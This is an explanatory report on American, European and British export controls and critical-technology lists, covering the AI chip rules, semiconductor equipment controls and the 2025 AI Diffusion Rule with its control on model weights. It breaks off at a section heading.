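In August 2018 Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, together with a law strengthening the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign takeovers. The Act, in Title 50 of the U.S. Code (War and National Defense), requires the president to run a continuing process to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments take part. The Act does not define either term.

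According to the text on FindLaw, officials must take three things into account:

- the development of the technology in foreign countries
- the effect that export controls may have on its development in the United States
- how effective the controls would be in limiting its spread to foreign countries.

The Act sets no weights or thresholds for these tests. Neural networks, the type of software behind most modern AI, are a weak candidate for control under them. Laboratories in many countries were developing neural networks in 2018 and publishing their methods, so an American control would have done little to stop their spread. It could also have hurt American laboratories, because the deemed export rule would have required licences for some of their foreign staff. Software for designing the newest kind of transistor is a much stronger candidate, because few companies make it, most of them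 American, and officials can recognise the product.

If officials identify a technology for control, the Commerce Department must require a licence to export it to countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The State Department must propose the control to the relevant international regime within a year. Some foreign investments in companies working on the technology must also be reported to CFIUS. Officials have good reason to be careful, because one decision can affect a company's exports, staff and investors.

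### Why few controls followed

In November 2018 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published 45 sample technologies in 14 categories, including AI and biotechnology. It asked how to choose among them and received 246 responses, but never published a final list.

BIS made even less progress on foundational technologies. It waited until August 2020 to ask for comments, named no technologies and asked the public how to define the term. It received 54 responses. In 2022 it stopped trying to separate "emerging" from "foundational" technologies.

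BIS's *Emerging Technology Division* reports 46 controls on items that the United States identified under the Act and other countries agreed to control. More than half cover chemicals that can be used to make weapons (24) or marine toxins (four). The Australia Group, the regime for chemical and biological weapons, agreed to 31 of the 46, and Wassenaar members agreed to the other 15. The latest control, on machines that make peptides (short chains of amino acids), dates from December 2024. None covers an AI model, although the Commerce Department used the Act against one in 2026.

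BIS lists only one control that the United States imposed alone under the Act's process for new technologies, a January 2020 restriction on software for training neural networks to analyse satellite images and similar data. BIS renewed the temporary control twice while American diplomats sought agreement at Wassenaar. They failed, and the control lapsed in January 2023.

Rafaelof blames BIS for having no clear method and making little use of outside experts. BIS's advisory committee on emerging technology began recruiting members in August 2018 but did not meet under its new mandate until May 2020, and its first three meetings produced no apparent conclusions. Meanwhile, officials increasingly used the Entity List, which let them restrict a particular company, such as Huawei, without defining a field of technology.

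The delay also affected investment screening. From October 2020 CFIUS used the export control lists to decide which investments companies had to report. Foreign investors put just over $17 billion into American AI start-ups in 2019 and 2020, and Rafaelof argues that a finished list would probably have made some of those deals reportable. CFIUS could still intervene without a finished list, as it did in May 2020 when it stopped Ekso Bionics, a Californian maker of robotic suits, from forming a joint venture with Chinese investors.

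Rafaelof attributes the missing list mainly to administrative failure, but the Act's tests also made a long list hard to justify. American companies could not remain the only source of many of the sample technologies. The narrower items that survived were easier to define and more likely to win allied support, though the United States would probably have adopted many of them anyway as a member of the two regimes.

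### The American, European and British lists

The White House keeps a separate list of critical and emerging technologies, first published in 2020. Europe and Britain have their own lists, and each government uses a different method.

| List | Who decides | Criteria | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| US "emerging and foundational" technologies, 2018 Act | President and four departments, with other agencies | Essential to national security; the Act's three tests | Export licences and some compulsory investment filings |
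| US critical and emerging technologies, updated 2026 | White House, with federal agencies | Critically important to national security, now or potentially | None directly; guides research and planning |
| EU critical technology areas, 2023 | European Commission; member states join the risk assessments | Transformative potential, civil and military use, human rights risk | None at first; a 2026 law requires investment screening in three of the areas |
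| UK critical technologies, 2023 and 2025 | Ministers | National strengths, growth and strategic advantage, without formal tests in the 2025 framework | None directly; guides policy and funding |

The National Science and Technology Council's *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2024) named 18 fields. Experts from 18 departments, agencies and offices proposed subfields that their organisations considered potentially critical, then agreed on a common list. The document stated that it should not be treated as a list of priorities for policy or funding.

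The Trump administration's list, in the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), has 14 fields and a more practical purpose. The strategy tells agencies to give American leadership in these fields a "dedicated focus" in their research, and promises more detailed plans for them. It also ranks the fields to some extent, naming 12 as priorities for military advantage. It groups the other two, biotechnology and quantum information, with AI as fields that could transform security in ways officials can't yet predict.

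The White House strategy also uses the list in dealing with allies. The United States is expanding cooperation with selected partners in fields such as AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology, and on protecting research and screening investment. The list does not specify what each partner may receive, so officials must settle that through licences, disclosure decisions and individual agreements.

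The EU started with more explicit criteria. In its *Commission Recommendation on critical technology areas for the EU's economic security* (2023), the European Commission considered whether a technology could greatly improve or change whole sectors, had both civilian and military uses, and could be misused to violate human rights. The human rights criterion covers harms, such as repressive surveillance, that a test for military use could miss.

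The European Commission's *List of 10 critical technology areas for the EU's economic security* (2023) sets out ten areas. The Commission picked four of them for urgent assessment: advanced semiconductors, AI, quantum technologies and biotechnologies. It asked member states to help assess these four by the end of 2023, judging how likely a harmful leak was and what effect it could have. They were to consider where Europe led, who else was important in the field, and which parts of the supply chain everyone depended on.

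The Commission insisted that listing an area did not mean that restrictions would follow. Only the assessments could justify measures, which might include funding or partnerships as well as controls. The Austrian Parliament's *Risk assessment and critical technologies* (2025) shows that an EU working party's agenda in September 2025 included Commission presentations on the four assessments. The results are subject to secrecy rules, so outsiders can't easily check whether the criteria made any difference. The EU also decided to review six more technologies, according to MLex's *Six critical technologies under EU scrutiny for economic security risks*.

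A 2026 EU regulation requires member states to screen foreign investment in technologies from three of the four priority areas, excluding biotechnology. Member states must require prior approval for foreign investment in companies that produce, research or develop the semiconductor, quantum or AI technologies listed in the regulation's annex, according to Baker McKenzie's *European Union Council backs major reform of investment screening* (2026). Member states previously chose their own sensitive sectors. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation* describes the scope as a compromise between national governments, which wanted a short list, and the European Parliament, which wanted a long one.

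Britain chose five critical technologies in March 2023: AI, engineering biology, future telecoms, semiconductors and quantum technologies. The Labour government elected in 2024 kept all five in its *Science and Technology Framework* (2025), only renaming future telecoms "advanced connectivity technologies". Ministers can support them with ten policy tools, including research funding, public purchasing and technical standards. To decide which takeovers need approval, Britain uses a separate list, which had 17 sectors when the law took effect in 2022.

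### Own, collaborate or access

Britain also has a framework for deciding how to obtain a technology once it has identified it as important. It comes from the government's 2021 Integrated Review of security, defence and foreign policy. The University of Cambridge's *The Own-Collaborate-Access (OCA) Framework* reproduces the official definitions:

- Own means that Britain has "leadership and ownership of new developments", from discovery to large-scale manufacture and sale.
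- Collaborate means that Britain can make "unique contributions" that allow it to achieve its goals with others.
- Access means that Britain acquires critical science and technology from elsewhere through "options, deals and relationships".

Britain chooses between ownership, collaboration and access based on how much control it needs for its defence and economic security, whether it could realistically build the capability, and how much economic and public benefit would follow. Even ownership, as officially defined, always involves some collaboration and access.

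Each option also has practical requirements. *Strategic Advantage through Science and Technology* (Saunders, 2023) draws on Saunders's experience as head of Britain's defence science laboratory, Dstl, from 2006 to 2012. To own a technology, Britain must assess its strength honestly and plan for every stage from basic research to large-scale production. To collaborate, it must have something its partner values equally. To buy, it needs enough expertise to specify what it wants, judge what it is getting and learn to use it. A pandemic or war can also cut off supplies when every country wants them.

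Semiconductors show why one answer seldom covers a whole field. Britain has a good record in chip design but does little manufacturing and depends on foreign supply chains, according to *UK National Security Advantage from Disruptive Technologies* (Hüsch and Buckley, 2025), a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. A reasonable way to apply the framework would be to divide the field into parts first.

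Britain has a case for making its own specialised chips when its armed forces can't safely buy them elsewhere. In 2024 the Ministry of Defence bought a small but important supplier, a factory in Newton Aycliffe, in north-east England, that makes gallium arsenide chips for military equipment.

Chip design is a better candidate for collaboration, because British engineers have expertise to share. Arm, based in Cambridge, designs processors that other companies make around the world. But Japan's SoftBank owns most of Arm, so the British government can benefit from the company's skills but cannot direct its business.

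Britain has little choice but to get the most advanced processors from other countries. A leading factory can cost more than $20 billion, while Britain's 2023 semiconductor strategy offered up to £1 billion over ten years for the whole industry. Britain can try to secure supplies through agreements with countries that make these chips, and can use its design expertise to be a more useful partner. It would still be vulnerable if a war closed factories in Taiwan.

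The framework is less helpful when a government's main aim is to keep a rival from owning something. In November 2022 British ministers ordered Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese parent, to sell at least 86 percent of a chip factory in Newport, Wales. The American company Vishay bought the factory. The sale removed Chinese control without making the factory British-owned, which doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories.

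### What to give up

Saunders recalls that earlier British lists were often contentious, because advocates lobbied for their technologies to be included while the compilers tried to concentrate on areas where independence was critical. Britain could not afford its own capability in everything. Saunders argues that the government needed to make long-term plans and stick to them, not "just publish a new list periodically".

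There is some evidence that the government made the "strategic choices" its framework promises, since the same five technologies remained after a change of governing party. The American list has also become shorter. Between 2024 and 2026 it went from 18 headings to 14 and from about 120 subfields to fewer than 90, so the headings were not just merged. Renewable energy, batteries and gas turbines were removed, while nuclear energy got its own heading. These changes match the new administration's energy policy more closely than any obvious change in the security value of batteries.

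A shorter list can still fail to settle the main question of where a country should compete. "Artificial intelligence" could mean training the largest models, designing chips for them or helping a hospital use existing software, and a country might be good at only one of these. The 2026 American strategy tells agencies to avoid competition that an adversary can counter with less effort, but it does not name a field where the United States should stop competing.

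Hüsch and Buckley interviewed 57 people, 30 of them in the public sector, and found that the British government's aims for new technologies in national security remained largely undefined. Officials spoke of "strategic advantage" without agreeing on what it meant or whether it should come from research, sales or use, so every technology could seem to be a priority.

They recommended choosing particular uses within each field and stating openly which technologies were not priorities, as the Netherlands does. They also wanted Britain to give up its ambition to be a "global tech superpower" and see itself as a medium-sized partner that is important in some areas. If Britain spread its money too thinly, it might have neither strong capabilities of its own nor much to offer allies.

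The criticism is persuasive because it comes partly from people inside the system, although the interviews are not a representative survey and some participants rejected the idea of a technology race altogether. Several departments were also assessing British technology separately and keeping most of the results private, which makes it hard to identify the weaker programmes, let alone persuade anyone to close them.

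### Matching controls outside Wassenaar

Governments that had listed quantum technology as a critical field still needed a precise export control to restrict sales of quantum computers abroad. The obvious place to agree on one was the Wassenaar Arrangement, but agreement became much harder after Russia, a member, invaded Ukraine in 2022. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, Russia vetoed several proposed additions to the control lists. A growing number of other members responded by adopting controls on those items themselves.

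Spain restricted quantum computers in 2023, and France, Britain and Canada followed in 2024 with nearly identical limits. The limits depend on how many working qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) a machine has and how often operations on them go wrong. They start at 34 qubits, where only very accurate machines need a licence. Machines with more qubits need one even at higher error rates, and those with at least 2,000 need one whatever their error rate.

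The governments did not publicly explain why they set the limit at 34 qubits. A large server can simulate a general 34-qubit machine by storing 2^34 numbers, one for each possible combination of qubit values. At 16 bytes each, these numbers take up about 275 gigabytes of memory. The limit therefore covers some machines whose calculations an ordinary computer could also do. It makes more sense as a precaution, since being able to build 34 very accurate qubits may help a team build many more.

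The United States adopted similar controls in September 2024. BIS restricted quantum computers, some advanced chipmaking equipment, technology for the newest transistors and certain metal 3D printers. It also created a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls. If another country had adopted an equivalent control on an item, American exporters could generally send that item there without applying for a licence. BIS kept a table of qualifying countries for each item, so a country could qualify for quantum computers but not for 3D printers.

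The exception rewarded countries for matching American controls, much as the AUKUS exemption did for Australia and Britain. It also reduced the risk that a country would import a restricted product freely and then resell it to China. But each government still had to pass its own rules, and any government that stayed out could set its own terms for the same goods.

Companies in the EU could also face different rules depending on where they were based, for example if Spain controlled a machine and another member state did not. The European Commission (2025) attributed the difficulty of reaching decisions to Russia's behaviour and proposed uniform controls for all 27 members. EU law lets the Commission update the common list when member states accept commitments through the international regimes. In May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments,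 "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", even though Wassenaar as a whole had not agreed. This gave the Commission a basis for adding quantum computers and chipmaking equipment. The new list took effect on 15 November 2025, according to Shibolet's *Developments in Global Trade Controls*.

The Wassenaar Arrangement was still functioning in December 2025, when its members agreed changes to its control lists. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) described the lists as "updated and improved", the same phrase used in the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024). SIPRI describes recent updates across the export control regimes as incremental.

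## Controls on AI chips and the ranking of countries, October 2022 to January 2025

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of AI chips to China without waiting for agreement at Wassenaar. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), officials said they would replace the control with an international one if a supplier group agreed on it. They justified the control by saying that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. They also said military-civil fusion made it hard to tell which Chinese buyers were harmless. The control therefore covered all of them, and officials would normally refuse a licence.

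BIS also restricted the machines that make advanced chips, and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make such chips. It restricted the machines without using the 2018 Act's process for emerging technologies, which would have required it to ask for public comments first. Companies later complained that nobody had consulted them properly. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment.

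### Why officials chose chips

Developers need data, algorithms and computing power to train an AI model. Researchers publish many of their algorithms, and anyone who gets hold of a dataset can copy it. Computing power comes from chips, which are physical objects, and training one of the largest models takes tens of thousands of them. Officials can count chips, limit how many a country receives and, at least in principle, send someone to check that they are still there.

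Few companies can make these chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train large models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them. TSMC uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon, with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. TSMC also uses American machines and software, so BIS could control chips from Taiwan through the foreign direct product rule. Under the 2018 Act's tests, AI chips were therefore a much better candidate for control than neural network software.

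Controls on chips also have weaknesses. A single chip can cost more than $25,000 and fit in a suitcase, which makes smuggling attractive. A Chinese company can also rent chips in a foreign data centre without importing any. BIS knew about this by 2023, when it asked cloud companies how to deal with it. BIS also exempted deemed exports from the new licence requirement for chips, so Chinese engineers at American companies could keep working with the technology. The exemption seems to conflict with the Bucy report's advice to guard know-how first, but American chip companies employ many foreign engineers and could not easily have replaced them.

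### Measuring an AI chip

The Wassenaar formula for computers was no use for AI chips, which mostly work with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. BIS needed a measure that would count short numbers without treating them as equal to long ones. In 2022 it multiplied a chip's peak speed by the bit length of each operation, and in 2023 it tidied up the definition and named the result total processing performance (TPP):

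TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform each second. In each operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is most of what it does when running a neural network. Manufacturers count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. An exporter can therefore usually calculate the score by multiplying the advertised speed by the bit length. If the chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. The exporter ignores the faster "sparse" speeds that some manufacturers advertise, which a chip reaches only when it can skip many zeros.

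Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992. It performs twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. BIS set the threshold at 4,800, just below the A100's TPP. The H100, introduced in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second and has a TPP of about 15,832, more than three times the threshold.

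BIS added a second measure, performance density, in 2023. It is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with modern, non-planar transistors. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a performance density of about 6.0.

| Chip | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
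| A100 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H100 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

### Chips made to fit the rules

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it reached the threshold of 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The rule included the second condition because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow links leave much of the chips' computing power unused. The Wassenaar limits on supercomputers had relied on the same idea.

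Nvidia responded by slowing the links. In November 2022 it announced the A800, an A100 with a link speed of 400 gigabytes a second, and the H800 followed in 2023. Both chips did the calculations for AI training as fast as the originals, and Nvidia could sell them to China without a licence. Engineers could partly make up for the slower links with careful programming. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

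Officials concluded that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable" training ability, and in October 2023 they dropped the link-speed condition. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, whatever its link speed. Buyers could still have avoided this threshold by combining many smaller chips, so the new rule also covered chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density was 5.92 or more. If an A100 were cut into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664 and an area of about 275 square millimetres. The density of each would still be 6.0, so all three would need a licence.

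The figure of 5.92 probably comes from the original threshold. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 and that density would have an area of about 811 square millimetres, close to the largest that a factory can print in one piece. The density test therefore applies roughly the same standard to small chips as the 4,800 threshold applies to very large ones.

BIS also created a lower grade for chips that a well-funded buyer could still use for training. It covered data-centre chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. A company could sell these to China after notifying BIS, which had 25 days to object. Chips for gaming and other consumer uses were exempt if their TPP was below 4,800, and a company could sell faster ones through the same notification process. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card exceeded 4,800, so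 Nvidia soon released a slightly slower version for China.

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the 2023 rule, keeping it just within the published limits. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold. It exceeds the 1,600 threshold, but chips between the two are controlled only if their performance density (TPP divided by chip area) is at least 3.2, and the H20's is 2.9. Nvidia achieved this by switching off much of an H100-sized chip, which lowered the TPP without changing the area. The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's TPP but uses nearly as much silicon.

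For some purposes, though, the H20 matched or beat the H100. When a trained model generates an answer, the chip spends much of its time fetching numbers from memory, and the H20 had faster memory. Nvidia could also give it the full 900-gigabyte links, because BIS no longer measured them. TPP is a fair guide to how fast a chip can train a model, but it is not a good measure of how fast the chip can run a trained model. In December 2024 BIS began restricting high-bandwidth memory, the type that sits beside AI chips, but the rule applied to separate memory parts, so Nvidia could still sell the H20.

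The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to many more countries, after officials read reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. It added other countries under US arms embargoes and a second group that included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Officials would normally approve sales to the second group, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in China or another embargoed country. Such a company needed a licence for the most powerful chips wherever in the world it was.

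### Dutch and Japanese machines

American companies make many of the machines in a chip factory, but they have strong competitors abroad. When the 2022 rule stopped Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from supplying China's most advanced factories, ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron and Nikon could in theory take some of their business. American officials therefore asked the Netherlands and Japan to adopt similar controls. They had already had one success with the Dutch government, which since 2019 had withheld permission for ASML to sell China its most advanced machines, those that use extreme ultraviolet light. They now wanted limits on the next most advanced type, immersion machines, which print through a thin layer of water and can be used to make quite advanced chips with extra steps.

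The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish its terms. Each then adopted its own rules, and neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government named China as the target.

Japan acted first, adding 23 types of equipment to its control list from 23 July 2023, including machines for lithography and for cleaning, etching and coating silicon. Exporters could use simpler licences for 42 friendly countries and territories but needed individual permission for others, including China.

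The Dutch controls took effect on 1 September 2023 and covered fewer machines, mainly because ASML dominates one step of the process. The main limit for immersion machines required a licence for those that could place one layer of a circuit on top of another with an error, known as overlay, of 1.5 nanometres (billionths of a metre) or less. This covered ASML's newer models but not two popular older ones, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.

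The controls also generally let suppliers keep repairing machines they had already sold and providing spare parts, without which a complex machine soon becomes unreliable. Chinese factories could still buy equipment for making older types of chip. Neither government copied the American rule against US citizens helping Chinese factories. The delay before the controls began also gave customers time to buy. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023, partly because ASML was working through older orders.

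The United States restricted the two older models itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), published the same day as the new chip rule, required an American licence for foreign immersion machines with an overlay error of up to 2.4 nanometres if they contained any American content and were going to an advanced Chinese factory. The Netherlands escaped this requirement in September 2024 by adding the machines to its own control list, using the limit the United States had chosen. ASML then applied for licences from the Dutch government instead of the American one.

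Washington still wanted its allies to restrict repairs and spare parts. In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that American officials had told allies the United States was considering a wider foreign direct product rule that could have covered Dutch and Japanese machines. A rule followed in December, with a title beginning "Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions" (Covington, *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework*, 2025). Its new provisions for equipment exempted shipments from Japan, the Netherlands and about 30 other countries, but not from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel.

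It is hard to tell how much the threat itself achieved. The Dutch and Japanese governments had agreed to the first controls 18 months before the threat became public, and both had their own worries about China's military. But they knew from the Huawei case how far the United States could extend its rules. The threat probably had more influence on the later changes, when allies were choosing between writing their own controls and having BIS apply controls to their companies. During the Cold War, a CoCom member could have vetoed or ignored such a proposal.

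### The country tiers of January 2025

The controls on China left open how to treat other countries. Companies were planning huge data centres in the Gulf and South-East Asia, and American officials worried that chips would be diverted from them to China or that the most capable AI models would end up in countries with weak security. On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, but the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule.

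The rule would have required a licence to send the most powerful chips to any country, but it gave most buyers ways to obtain one or avoid needing one. It sorted countries into three groups.

The first group contained 18 favoured partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. BIS chose them by two tests: the government had to have measures to stop advanced technology from being diverted, and the country had to have an "ecosystem" that would encourage companies to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. A country's laws and enforcement record can show whether it meets the first test, but the second depends heavily on judgement.

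Companies in these countries could buy any number of chips without a licence, but each had to sign an undertaking not to pass the chips to anyone based outside the group, and not to rent outsiders enough computing power to train a model covered by the new controls. For orders above a TPP of 253 million (about 16,000 H100s), the seller had to give BIS the undertaking before shipping, according to JD Supra. The company's headquarters mattered as well as its location, so a data centre in Berlin with a Polish parent would not qualify.

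The third group contained Macau and 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The strict rules that already applied to them did not change.

The middle group contained all the other countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. Buyers in these countries had several options. The table converts the amounts from TPP to H100s by dividing by 15,832.

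| Buyer | Limit | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Company in a favoured country | None, with a signed undertaking | No limit |
| Small buyer in the middle group | TPP of 26.9 million a year | About 1,700 |
| All other unvalidated buyers in one middle-group country, 2025 to 2027 | TPP of 790 million in total, or 1.58 billion with a government agreement | About 49,900, or 99,800 |
| "National" validated company | Its own allowance in each country | Up to 320,000 over two years |
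| "Universal" validated company | 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one middle-group country | Depends on the company's size |
| Buyer in an arms-embargoed country | Officials normally refuse | Effectively none |

Small buyers, including most hospitals and universities, needed no licence, and their chips did not count towards the national total. A company wanting more chips had to apply for a licence and show a purchase order or similar contract. BIS would normally approve applications until the country reached its cap and refuse them after that, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. BIS planned to publish each country's running total.

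The cap was a fixed amount of TPP, so it would allow fewer chips as chips improved. Nvidia's B200, which was just reaching customers, has a TPP of about 36,000, so a country buying only B200s would have reached its limit at about 22,000 chips.

Adding up all the chips that went to a country gave BIS a way to deal with the clusters of computers that had undermined the Clinton administration's computer tiers, but the method depended on knowing where every chip was.

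### Validated companies

A company that wanted to build large data centres in the middle group of countries could ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to validate it as a trusted partner. It had to meet standards for physical security, staff screening and supply chains, and protect its data to the level that the US government requires for its most sensitive unclassified cloud services. Once validated, it no longer needed a licence for each shipment, and its chips did not count towards the host country's cap. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gives the example of a company that first uses part of a country's cap and, after validation, gets its own.

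Companies from almost any country outside the embargoed group could apply for "national" status, which covered one host country at a time. Only companies with headquarters in the United States or the 18 favoured countries could get "universal" status, which let them build in many countries without a separate application for each. Companies with universal status had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in the United States and the favoured countries, and could put no more than 7 percent in any other single country. American companies with this status also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

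An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could put up to 70,000 of them (7 percent) in India, more than the standard cap for all of India's unvalidated buyers combined, and another 70,000 in Brazil. Its total outside the favoured group of countries could not exceed 250,000. These limits would rise as the company grew, but a smaller company could easily exceed 7 percent by building one very large data centre in a country outside the group.

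The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet on the rule, states that the aim was to let companies expand abroad "while keeping frontier training at home". The national status was generous in absolute terms, but a foreign company had to ask the American government for it separately for each country.

### The first control on model weights

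The AI Diffusion Rule also contained the first American export control on model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training. BIS gave them a new entry on the Commerce Control List, 4E091. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without paying for the training, and can copy them and send them anywhere at once. The owner may not notice the theft because, unlike with a stolen chip, nothing is missing.

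The entry covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Sending such weights abroad would need a licence, which officials would normally refuse outside the 18 favoured countries, according to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. Companies from the United States and the favoured countries could use an exception to store their own weights abroad, but not in arms-embargoed countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to some weights that companies trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

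Officials chose training compute because they could calculate it before anyone had tested a model. The threshold was then far above the compute used to train most existing models. Outside researchers estimated that OpenAI had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, to train GPT-4, which was released in 2023.

But compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters a model uses per word fragment, multiplied by the number of fragments it reads. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters per fragment and read 14.8 trillion fragments. By this estimate, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold, yet it came close to leading American models on many tests. As algorithms improve, a fixed threshold lets through increasingly capable models, much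 as faster workstations came to exceed the old limits on supercomputers.

The control did not apply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. BIS also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since restricting them would achieve little. This exemption was a foreign availability test that would update automatically, because each stronger open model would raise the threshold for control. A developer could also exempt its own model by publishing the weights, which makes sense legally but is strange as security policy.

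BIS placed no new restrictions on using a model over the internet. A customer in Vietnam could use the most powerful American model through an app, because the weights stayed in the company's data centre. Officials saw this as a way to share the benefits of AI while keeping control of the technology. The policy was based on the assumptions that the danger lay in owning a model and that a company could detect and stop a customer who was misusing one.

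### The case for ranking countries

BIS argued that sending advanced chips or weights outside the United States increased the risk of theft or diversion, even when they went to an honest buyer in an allied country. But American companies needed foreign customers and foreign sites for their data centres, and people elsewhere could use AI for medicine, farming and education. A ban would have lost those benefits. In a free market, the largest data centres would have been built wherever power was cheap and subsidies were available.

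Separating small purchases from very large ones was a reasonable way to deal with this. An H100 typically runs at about 40 percent of its advertised 16-bit speed during a large training run. At that rate, 1,700 of them would need nearly five years to perform 10^26 operations, so they are too few to train a frontier model. A country's full allowance of 50,000 could do it in about two months if they were all in one place. BIS said that buyers under the cap could develop any model short of the frontier. Leading developers were increasing their training compute severalfold each year, so 50,000 H100s would probably have been too few for a frontier model by 2027, but in early 2025 the cap was only slightly below what one required.

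The caps were also meant to change behaviour. A company could escape them by improving its security, and a government could double its allowance by aligning its export controls, energy policy and technology security with American policy. The AUKUS exemption had worked similarly. If the most powerful models took a few years to spread, governments would also have time to learn what each generation could do before others could copy it.

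### Objections from allies and industry

The favoured group included only 10 of the EU's 27 members. The European Commission objected on the day the rule came out, arguing that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. The division also conflicted with the EU's single market, in which a German company can normally sell a computer to a Polish company as easily as to another German one. Poland, which belongs to NATO and hosts thousands of American troops, protested publicly. Its group included countries with no military ties to the United States, as well as Israel, Switzerland, Singapore and India.

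BIS published no assessment of individual countries, so Poland could not find out which of the two tests it had failed or what it would have to do to move up. BIS could have answered that a military ally may still be bad at stopping smugglers.

The uniform cap was even cruder. ArentFox Schiff pointed out that it gave India and the Solomon Islands the same allowance, and predicted a "compliance nightmare". The cap of 50,000 chips mattered in places such as the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India and Malaysia, where companies were planning data centres on that scale. It would never have affected most of the middle group, since few small countries had any prospect of buying that many of the world's most expensive chips. Setting individual limits for the countries it did affect would have been simpler, but officials would have had to name the governments they didn't trust.

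The chip and cloud industries strongly opposed the rule. Nvidia complained that officials had written more than 200 pages of rules in secret. Ken Glueck, an executive at the cloud company Oracle, predicted that the rule would be among the most destructive ever to hit the American technology industry. Oracle had recently announced a $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia and was smaller than the leading cloud companies, so the 7 percent limit would have been tighter for it. These companies had a financial interest, but the complaint about consultation was fair, because BIS issued the rule, which would govern chip sales to the entire world, before asking for comments.

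At least one AI company, Anthropic, backed the tiers. It wanted to reduce the number of chips that small buyers could get without a licence, because smugglers could split a large order among many such buyers. It also wanted to make it easier for middle-tier countries with good security to get more chips.

The most serious objection was that countries in the middle group would turn to Chinese suppliers, as Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned in February 2025. His warning is harder to dismiss as self-interest than Oracle's, because Microsoft was one of the companies best placed to get universal status. If the Gulf states built their data centres around Huawei chips, the United States would lose the sales and its influence over how the data centres were used.

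In early 2025 this was a distant threat. Huawei could not make enough AI chips even for China's own companies, largely because the controls on chipmaking machines had held back the factories it used. A buyer that reached the American cap would have had trouble finding 50,000 comparable Chinese chips at any price, and could more easily have rented computing power from a validated American company. The warning is more convincing over ten years, because engineers who learn to write software for one maker's chips are slow to change. Much would have depended on whether BIS, which had set the caps only until 2027, raised them as Chinese production grew.

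## AI chip exports after the country tiers were dropped, May 2025 to November 2026

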